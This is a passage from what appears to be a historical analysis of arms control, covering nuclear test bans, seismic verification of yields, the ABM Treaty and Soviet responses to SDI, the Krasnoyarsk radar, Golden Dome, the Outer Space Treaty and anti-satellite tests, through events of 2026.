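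American aircraft and seismic stations picked up the first Soviet explosion at once and would have picked up any large test in the air, so poor detection of tests did not cause this collapse. Outsiders could not see preparations for testing, which the halt did not forbid. Early in 1962 Kennedy demanded that any treaty include inspection for test preparations as well as for tests, TIME reported, and in March he vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

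Khrushchev also had little to lose by ending the halt. The Americans had already said they could end it whenever they liked, and no inspections, data or concessions depended on it. He gave about two days' notice, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the naval treaties.

### The 1963 treaty

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, often called the Partial Test Ban, on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but banned underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. Washington and Moscow had first tried for a complete ban, but they could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year to check whether suspicious tremors were nuclear tests. Kennedy came down to seven, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Leaving most underground tests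 out of the ban removed the need for inspectors, because each side could detect tests everywhere else with its own aircraft, seismic stations and satellites.

The treaty still frightened some Americans. In October 1961 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had boasted that his country had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight, and Soviet scientists had since exploded warheads at high altitude. Edward Teller, a chief designer of the American hydrogen bomb, told the Senate that the United States could not build a good missile defence without testing in the atmosphere. A Senate subcommittee under John Stennis shared much of his concern. Critics also pointed to the Soviet lead in very large warheads, as the biggest Soviet test had been 50 megatons and the biggest American one 15.

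Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, answered that the United States could build a bomb of 50 or 60 megatons for its B-52 bombers without further tests, and had little use for one. On missile defence, he argued that the main uncertainties were in radar, interceptor speed and telling warheads from decoys, and that atmospheric tests would not resolve most of them. Both sides accepted that the Soviets led in very high yields but disagreed on whether the lead mattered.

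The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the treaty on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

1. a continuing programme of underground tests;
2. well-funded weapons laboratories able to keep their scientists;
3. the facilities and equipment to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviets broke the treaty;
4. better means of detecting violations.

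Kennedy accepted the safeguards in writing, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The third safeguard responded directly to the surprise Soviet test series of 1961. If the United States could resume testing in weeks instead of months, another such series would gain Moscow much less. The safeguards were a hedge that the Soviets could observe and had no reason to mistake for cheating.

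The 1963 treaty was shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues. Afterward the United States exploded about 700 more devices and the Soviet Union nearly 500, almost all underground. The ban ended most fallout without making either military give up much that it badly wanted, which is one reason it lasted. It also survived small breaches. Underground tests on both sides sometimes leaked debris across borders, and each government complained but stayed in the treaty.

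The treaty deprived weapon scientists of data on the effects of explosions in the air. France had not signed and was testing in the Pacific, and the Pentagon monitored those tests under a programme called NICE DOG, partly to collect information about weapons effects (National Security Archive, 2013). State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, overruled them. China had not signed either. Memoranda published in *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) show the State Department's alarm when President Jimmy Carter offered to help Deng Xiaoping test underground.

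### The 150-kiloton dispute

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments agreed to exchange geological data and calibration test results, but only after ratification. Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of posts by arms control specialists, that the treaty then stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Both sides said they would observe the limit anyway, but without ratification the Americans did not get the data that might have settled the argument.

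Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from its magnitude, and the conversion depends on the rock under the test site. Nevada lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that carries it well, so the same bomb registers more strongly there. Seismologists' later formulas for well-coupled explosions are roughly

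Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Someone who applied the Nevada formula to Soviet tests would get these results:

| True yield at Semipalatinsk (kilotons) | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.72 | 170 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 320 |
| 150 | 6.08 | 470 |

Without a correction, a Soviet test at a third of the limit would have looked like a violation. American analysts knew about the difference and subtracted a correction, so official estimates were never as far off as the figures in the last column. But for years they subtracted too little, and they disagreed on the right amount. In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists outside the government, and some inside it, thought the Soviets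 were keeping to the limit.

Better measurements gradually narrowed the gap. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Semipalatinsk site, and the readings supported the view that the rock there carried seismic signals well. The American and Soviet governments then held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured one of the other's explosions at close range, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and they could calculate the yield from how fast it shortened, without any assumption about distant rock.

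Seismologists could then compare a directly measured Soviet yield with the magnitude recorded by stations around the world. The experiment showed that each side could let the other's technicians work next to a live weapon. It left some questions open, since one explosion is a small sample and some American officials still preferred the cable to seismology. In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that provided for on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December.

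Washington thus kept to the limit for years even though it believed, probably wrongly, that its rival was probably cheating. The limit was easy to keep because few of the warheads that either side wanted needed a test above 150 kilotons. If the treaty had forbidden something the Pentagon badly wanted, the same faulty estimates might have ended it.

### A ban that never took effect

The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. IPPNW, a federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, reports in *30 years later* (2026) that the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September 1996, after negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the consensus their rules required. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation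 Treaty all take this to include any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. That standard would forbid most of the Los Alamos experiments of 1960.

The treaty has never come into force because all 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first, and nine have not. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing America's long failure to ratify.

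The comprehensive test ban's monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. Its stations record tremors and sound in the air and oceans, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They detected all six North Korean tests, the last in 2017. Short-notice inspections, which could settle doubtful cases, cannot begin until the treaty is in force. For now, the ban is therefore a set of national moratoria monitored by a very good detection system, which is much more than the states that halted testing in 1958 had.

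### "On an equal basis"

In late October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Test Moratorium* points out that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, because Vladimir Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that Trump had not meant explosions.

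On 6 February 2026 DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. The Russian tests were allegedly very small hydronuclear explosions. DiNanno's charge against China was new and more specific. He said that China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons, had tried to hide them by decoupling, and had carried one out on 22 June 2020. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from the Lop Nur test site.

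The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring system, replied on 17 February that it had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. Its network can identify a nuclear test of about 500 tons or more, but these events were far below that level, so the data could not show what caused them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

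China called the accusation a pretext for American tests. Its ambassador in Vienna said that the CTBTO had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That fairly summarised the organisation's first response, but the statement of 17 February left open whether a test had taken place.

Decoupling makes the American charge possible but doesn't make it likely. Liang cites a 2012 report by the U.S. National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in salt once cut the apparent yield of a test by a factor of 70. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, the factor would be about 20 to 40, so a decoupled 200-ton test there would look like one of 5 to 10 tons. Such a test would not bring a breakthrough either. The academies thought that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, and that larger ones,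 up to a kiloton, could help improve the implosion designs that set off modern warheads.

The dates suggest that the suspicion did not by itself cause the American order. The State Department had voiced concern about Lop Nur in 2019, and by 2021 it had concluded that Russia, and possibly China, had held very small tests. Washington kept to its moratorium for four more years. The order also came only weeks after an official certification of the American arsenal, which involves the heads of the weapons laboratories (Foreign Service Journal, 2026), so a sudden technical need is an unlikely explanation. The suspicion may still matter more now than it did then, because officials use it to justify their next steps. In August 2026, Yeaw said that suspected Chinese testing justified preparations to resume explosive tests, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*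 (Salem, 2026). *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that he had earlier ruled out large atmospheric tests.

*Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) defends the order by arguing that rivals are testing while the United States is not. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), the experts interviewed for Defense News thought American tests would backfire because other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has more than a thousand past tests to draw on, compared with China's 45. If China gained from a few hidden blasts, it would presumably gain much more from an open series.

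According to the Arms Control Association, the treaty had 188 signatories by October 2026 and no state was openly violating it. Nobody outside the American government had confirmed the charges. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off ordinary chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests (NNSA 2026). According to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026), Moscow said it would keep to the ban unless others tested, and called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium.

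American and Chinese officials had been talking informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and possibly test sites, according to a CNN report summarised by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026). China raised the idea first.

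## Did limits on missile defence and space weapons survive new technology?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in Moscow on 26 May, allowed each side two sites of up to 100 interceptors, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept the system it had built around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, but Congress voted to close the site almost as soon as it opened.

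The value of a missile shield depends on who strikes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 2,000 warheads and one side has a shield that can stop 200. If the other side attacks with everything, 1,800 warheads get through. But if the side with the shield strikes first and destroys all but 250 of its enemy's warheads, only 50 get through in retaliation. A mediocre shield is therefore far more useful to an attacker than to a victim, and its owner's rival has reason to build more missiles. In an estimate from the early 1980s, which Podvig quotes, American intelligence analysts said Soviet planners would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened retaliation.

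The usual explanation for the treaty, the search for stability, is probably incomplete. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that this search alone cannot explain the superpowers' agreements. Both governments also wanted to settle the German question, stop other states from getting the bomb, and quiet allies and citizens who were tired of paying for the Cold War.

Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had spent the years since 1972 arguing over numbers of weapons while the race in technology went on. The ABM Treaty did include provisions for technology that did not yet exist. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Under a separate agreed statement, if either side created a system "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, the two would discuss how to limit it.

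### What Moscow made of Star Wars

Reagan announced his missile shield on 23 March 1983, and the programme formally became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) the following January. It paid for research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to escape retaliation. The United States was also building more accurate long-range missiles and was about to station new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders saw the shield and the missiles as parts of one plan.

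In private, Soviet officials were slower to react. Podvig worked from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department. The commission that oversaw Soviet military industry scheduled about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could link none of their topics to Reagan's plan. Soviet scientists also had reason to doubt that the technology would work. Their own attempt to build high-power lasers for missile defence had failed in 1978. After Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

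The Soviet defence industry, however, was quite enthusiastic about the American programme. In July 1985 it won approval for two large packages of work, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for space weapons. They were meant to provide the technical base for a many-layered shield by 1995, in case one became necessary. Few of the projects were new. SK-1000 included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite then in development, and even the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably bundled the projects together to get more reliable funding. Ovchinnikov had used American genetics to win funding in much the same way.

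Research of this kind was permitted, so most of the July 1985 programme was hedging. The S-550, a defence for especially important sites, was more doubtful because it was to be mobile or at least movable, with flight tests planned for 1990. The treaty banned developing or testing mobile defences, so tests of a truly mobile system would have broken it. Podvig lists three projects that reached flight tests by 1990, and the S-550 is not among them.

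The United States also feared a Soviet breakthrough. In its 1985 booklet *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon said that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, and printed a drawing of a beam rising from the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes Velikhov's proposal in February 1987 to invite Americans to the site. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was, and the leadership refused. Velikhov finally took a group there in July 1989. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, saw lasers no better than the industrial kind on sale in the West and called the site "sort of a relic". The Soviet government had let its rival overestimate it because the truth was embarrassing, whereas the transparency–security trade-off usually concerns a state that hides its strengths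 or its vulnerable points.

### Rereading the treaty

The treaty allowed SDI to do laboratory research but not to test a weapon in orbit. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty did allow such tests if the weapon used new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument for this reading, which became known as the broad interpretation.

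Sofaer's case depended on the treaty's definition of an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. If the definition covers only those devices, so do the bans in Article V, and lasers fall under the separate agreed statement, which restricts the deployment of new systems but does not mention testing them. Under the older, narrow reading, "currently" only describes the technology of 1972, so Article V forbids testing any space-based defence, whatever technology it uses. The agreed statement then applies only to new devices at the fixed land sites that the treaty permits.

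The narrow interpretation was the stronger one. The Nixon administration had explained the treaty to the Senate that way in 1972, and most of the American negotiators, including their leader, Gerard Smith, rejected Sofaer's broad interpretation. Senator Sam Nunn studied the ratification record and reached the same conclusion in 1987. Reagan said that the broad interpretation was legally justified but that his programme would keep to the narrow one, and from late 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally dropped the broad interpretation in 1993. If Washington had acted on the broad interpretation, the treaty would have stayed in force without one of its most important bans.

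Moscow wanted to change the treaty in the opposite direction. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons on condition that SDI research stay in the laboratory. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department, Reagan complained that this condition would make the treaty stricter than its terms. He was right, since the treaty let each side test fixed land-based defences at agreed ranges. The summit broke up over the issue.

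### Cheaper to beat than to copy

Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American shield. This led to two programmes, approved in the summer of 1987, one to help missiles get through the shield and the other to destroy its satellites.

A space-based defence would have its best chance of destroying a missile while the engines were still burning, because the missile is then bright, slow and in one piece. Soviet engineers proposed engines that would burn out sooner, coatings to absorb heat, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also studied giving a heavy missile eight separate second stages, which would have presented the defence with many targets much earlier in the flight. For the later part of the flight, they planned better decoys and warheads that could manoeuvre.

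Most of these measures used proven technology and needed no breakthrough. By Soviet estimates, the anti-satellite programme would cost about five percent as much as D-20 and less than one percent as much as SK-1000. Soviet cost figures are unreliable, as Podvig warns, but the difference is so large that it is probably real. The military shelved the measures for penetrating a missile shield, which were contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

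A memo from January 1987 compared four possible futures. In two of them the United States left the ABM Treaty, and in one of those the Soviet Union responded by leaving SALT II, the 1979 agreement limiting long-range missiles. Moscow did not leave the ABM Treaty first in any of the four. It had little reason to, because leaving would have freed the Americans to test in space and removed Congress's main argument for holding SDI back, and Soviet industry could not have won a competition in lasers.

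### Why Gorbachev untied the package

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without waiting for a deal on SDI. Podvig attributes this flexibility largely to the countermeasures, which gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles while the American programme continued. The dates only partly support this, because the countermeasures did not receive final approval until that summer. But some of the work had begun by 1984, so leaders could already have known the outlines of the plan.

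Savranskaya and Blanton explain the February decision better in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Gorbachev had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" as early as March 1986, and by early 1987 the fear had faded. Velikhov and other scientists had persuaded him that the shield was not feasible, and two summits had made him trust Reagan more. The final push came from a memorandum his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him on 25 February. Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics that Reagan's term was running out, the Republican right was strong, and a quick separate agreement was the only way to get a larger one while Reagan was still in office. Politburo notes in the National Security Archive suggest that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research by 30 October 1986, before either the memorandum or the countermeasure plans.

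Podvig's explanation better fits what happened next. At the Washington summit in December 1987, the Soviet Union in effect stopped treating missile defence as an obstacle to cuts in long-range weapons. By then it had approved an affordable response to SDI.

The Soviet handling of Skif-DM, a mock-up of an orbiting laser weapon, shows how much the leadership's priorities had changed. In 1985 the leadership ordered industry to hurry the spacecraft into orbit. In February 1987 officials cancelled onboard experiments that might have looked like weapons tests, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May a software error kept the craft from reaching orbit, which probably saved Gorbachev some embarrassment.

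SDI neither drove the Soviet Union out of the treaty nor discouraged it from building missiles. Podvig (2013) writes that the programme never came close to producing a workable defence and that Moscow responded with several projects for better missiles. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, share Colin Gray's doubt that American programmes drove Soviet ones. They quote Harold Brown, a former defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." But their disagreement with Podvig is narrower than it sounds, because they also cite a 1995 Pentagon study which found that the Soviet Union did respond to American technical advances, while the needs of its own factories determined how many weapons it built. Katayev's papers similarly show that most of the "answer" to SDI was older work under a new name, but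 that Moscow approved an aircraft-launched anti-satellite missile two weeks after the second American test of a similar one.

### A radar in the wrong place

In July 1983, an American spy satellite spotted a large new radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. American analysts thought the Soviet Union must have planned it at least five years earlier. If so, the radar was not a response to Reagan's speech four months before the discovery.

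The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside a country could also guide interceptors, and because large radars take years to build, an illegal one would be the first sign that a state was preparing a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk station was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

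Twenty American senators thought the radar was probably meant to manage a missile battle, since it was close to Soviet missile fields and its inland position reduced warning time by at least six minutes. In June 1986 the CIA concluded that the Soviets had built it to close a gap in their early warning to the north-east, and had put it near existing transport to save money. That report stayed secret until 2000. The CIA was almost certainly right. In a note of December 1986, Katayev told his superiors that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward to cover the north-eastern missile threat. Soviet diplomats were still telling the Americans that it tracked objects in space.

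The Soviet Union covertly broke the rule to build the radar cheaply, not because of arms-race pressure. It was entitled to the warning it wanted from the radar.

In September 1987 Velikhov took members of the U.S. Congress to the site, where they took more than a thousand photographs. In October Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz replied that only dismantling would be enough. Soviet ministers still hoped to get something in return. Their memo of November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, pointed to a new American radar in Greenland that was also outside the permitted locations.

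The Reagan administration then considered calling the radar a "material breach", which would have allowed it to suspend some or all of the treaty. Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, sent Reagan a staff paper in July 1988, published as *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Most officials thought the radar met the definition, but no agency proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Some warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak and might lead Congress to pass laws holding the United States to the treaty, which would hurt SDI. So an administration that wanted looser limits had a legal way to suspend them and did not use it. Both options in the paper instead made the radar's removal a condition for any new treaty on long-range weapons.

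That had some effect. Later in July Moscow offered to dismantle the station, while still denying any violation (*Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, Los Angeles Times). In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, and that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts that the leadership needed time, because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' memo two years before. The radar never went into operation.

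### Leaving the treaty

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. His stated reason was the threat from terrorists and "rogue states", not Russia. He said the treaty hindered the government from protecting Americans against their missile attacks. In the notice, the United States said that other states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some were developing long-range missiles to deliver them.

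This fear had some basis. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, a few weeks after a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that a hostile state could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made Congress less willing to oppose withdrawal. But Rumsfeld and many other Republicans had wanted to leave the treaty for years, so the attacks probably affected the timing more than the decision. The case also shows a weakness of two-party treaties, since even perfect Russian compliance would not have removed the American government's reason for leaving, which was the threat from North Korea and Iran, and neither was a party to the treaty.

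The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had few consequences at first. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russian security, and he and Bush signed a treaty reducing long-range warheads in May 2002. Russia did, however, declare that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The missile defence system that the United States then built was small, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California by the end of 2017.

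Russia's longer-term response came from Soviet work to counter SDI. In 1987 Soviet designers began Albatros, a project to build a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to get under a missile defence. They tested the glider in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, this time in response to the new American defences. Putin presented its successor, Avangard, in 2018 as a consequence of the American withdrawal, and it entered service in 2019. Putin's claim is too simple, because the glider is older than the withdrawal, but Russia would have had much less use for it without American missile defences.

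### Golden Dome

The limits of the 2001 argument lasted until January 2025, when President Trump ordered plans for a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any opponent, including Russia and China. The officer in charge, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest plan in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage, due by 2028, would combine existing systems to stop an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology such as directed energy.

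The most contested part of Golden Dome is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which does not yet exist. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Scoles (2026) explains in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the fleet could require thousands of weapons. So many could be needed because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes, so only a small part of the fleet is close enough to a given launch site at any moment to reach a rising missile.

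Guetlein estimates the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would do everything in Trump's order. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO's analysts. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators complained about the gap in November 2026 and asked for an independent estimate. They also offered $9.4 billion for 2027 on top of a small regular budget, after the Pentagon had requested most of its money through a separate bill. Guetlein had warned in August that the dispute put the programme at risk.

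The ABM Treaty banned testing interceptors in orbit, but no treaty now in force forbids it unless the weapon is nuclear.

### What the Outer Space Treaty bans

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October. The first paragraph of Article IV bars parties from placing in orbit around the Earth any objects "carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", installing such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in outer space in any other way. The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there.

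The Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, weapons fired from the ground at satellites, military satellites, or nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. The treaty also allows states to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, because the ban applies only once a state puts one there. Parties can ask to visit one another's stations on the Moon, but the treaty provides no way to inspect a satellite.

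The superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban in 1967. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, is less accurate than a missile, and is harder to keep under control. Both governments had also seen that a nuclear explosion in space could damage satellites. In July 1962 an American test of 1.4 megatons, about 400 km above the Pacific, created a belt of radiation that damaged or disabled several of them, including a British one.

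### Most of an orbit

The treaty had been in force for less than a month when the United States announced that the Soviet Union was testing a way around it. On 3 November 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, described a fractional orbital bombardment system. An ordinary long-range missile climbs to more than 1,000 km, so the American warning radars, which faced north, could detect it coming over the Arctic. The Soviet rocket would instead put its warhead into a low orbit at about 150 km, and a braking rocket would drop it on the target before it had completed an orbit. The warhead could come from the south, where the United States had almost no radars, and nobody tracking it could be sure where it would fall until the braking rocket fired.

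McNamara said the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system did not violate the Outer Space Treaty, because the treaty banned putting nuclear warheads in orbit and the system's warhead would come down before completing one. The tests were almost certainly legal, since Washington had no reason to think the test vehicles carried real warheads. McNamara's argument is much weaker for a launch with a real warhead, because the treaty's ban does not require a full orbit, and an object moving at orbital speed is in orbit until something slows it down.

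He could accept a generous reading because the system did not worry him much. It was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead, and the United States had considered and rejected something similar. Over-the-horizon radars were on the way, and satellites soon began to detect launches anywhere. The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers from 1969. SALT II banned fractional orbital systems in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but Moscow had taken the launchers out of service by early 1983. This was the clearest circumvention of the Outer Space Treaty, and the treaty survived it easily.

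The idea came back in summer 2021, when China sent a gliding vehicle most of the way round the world. China called it a test of a reusable spacecraft. American officials compared the vehicle to the Soviet system, which was a response to radars. A larger American missile shield would give China more reason to pursue a similar system.

### Shooting at satellites

No treaty bans destroying satellites in general, though the ABM Treaty and later agreements barred interference with those used to check compliance. Restraint has come mostly from national promises. Since 1968, the Soviet Union had been testing a satellite that approached its target and exploded beside it. In August 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that it would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other states also refrained. Podvig found that the pledge continued an older Soviet campaign for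 a ban, which scientists in several countries had also been pressing for, and was not a reply to SDI.

On 13 September 1985 an American F-15 fired a missile that destroyed an ageing American satellite. The Soviet Union could then have treated its promise as void, but it held no further tests against targets in orbit. That December the U.S. Congress barred further American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained, and in 1988 the Pentagon cancelled the weapon. The two countries' separate halts had become something like an agreement, though it was neither negotiated nor written down.

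Soviet restraint was mostly limited to testing. The armed forces kept their existing system on duty and industry worked on several replacements. When the foreign ministry tried to have one of them cancelled in 1989 and 1990, industry successfully argued that the country might need it against American missile-defence satellites, or as a bargaining chip. In November 1990 designers flew a different interceptor on a suborbital path. The testing halt had held back the upgraded system, which entered service in 1991 and left service in 1993. China later ended a lull in testing of more than twenty years, and Russia and the United States then tested again too.

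| Date | State | Approximate height of satellite | Tracked debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | 525 km | About 300 pieces |
| January 2007 | China | 865 km | More than 3,000 |
| February 2008 | United States | 250 km | Fewer than 200 |
| March 2019 | India | 280 km | More than 100 |
| November 2021 | Russia | 480 km | More than 1,500 |

All four states destroyed their own satellites, so none attacked another state. The thin upper atmosphere drags debris down within weeks or months from 250 km, but hardly at all from 865 km, and much of the Chinese debris is still in orbit. The United States said it shot down its satellite in 2008 to keep a tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground. It used a modified missile-defence interceptor, which showed how similar missile-defence and anti-satellite weapons are. A state that builds many interceptors to stop missiles in space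 also gains many ways to hit satellites.

After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of missiles that climb directly to hit a satellite. In December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same, with Russia and China against and India abstaining. More than thirty other states have since made the same pledge.

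The pledge is easy to check because nobody can hide a cloud of debris, but it restricts little. A state can still own anti-satellite weapons, test them against an empty point in space, and develop lasers, jammers and satellites that attack other satellites. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it had the most to lose from debris because it had more satellites than anyone else.

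### The alleged nuclear weapon

On 14 February 2024 Mike Turner, chair of the U.S. House intelligence committee, publicly called on President Joe Biden to declassify information about a serious national security threat. The White House confirmed the next day that Russia was developing, but had not deployed, an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Officials later said they meant a nuclear device for use in orbit. Such a weapon would damage satellites across a wide region of space regardless of who owned them, as the 1962 test did by accident.

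Putin replied on 20 February that Russia was categorically against putting nuclear weapons in space, and his defence minister denied that any such project existed. In April the United States and Japan put a resolution to the UN Security Council that restated the ban in Article IV and called on states not to develop weapons of this kind. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia called the text a political trick and proposed a ban on all weapons in space instead. The veto does not support Russia's denial, but it is poor evidence of a secret programme, since Russia had sought a wider ban for years.

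In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail about a Russian satellite that American officials had connected with the project. It was almost certainly Cosmos 2553, launched on 5 February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 km up. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under radiation. Stewart answered that no other spacecraft used that region, and that the radiation there was higher than in ordinary low orbits but not high enough for the accelerated testing Russia described. American officials did not say there was a warhead on board.

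In April 2025 Reuters reported that Cosmos 2553 seemed to have spun out of control at times during the previous year, according to radar data from the tracking company LeoLabs and images from other firms. The satellite may have stopped working properly, but its failure would not show that the project had ended. Its unusual orbit gives the American charge some support, but the public evidence is much weaker than the satellite photographs of Krasnoyarsk. Even if the charge is true, Russia would break Article IV only when it put a warhead in orbit, which it could do with a single launch.

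## Do allies keep promises to share a technology?

A sharing agreement obliges a state to hand something over, whereas the treaties on missile defence and space committed rivals not to build, test or deploy certain weapons. The best-documented sharing agreements concern the atomic bomb. American presidents signed three promises of atomic cooperation with Britain between 1943 and 1945, but most of that cooperation had stopped by the end of 1946. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957 and withdrew the offer less than two years later.

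### How Britain lost its place

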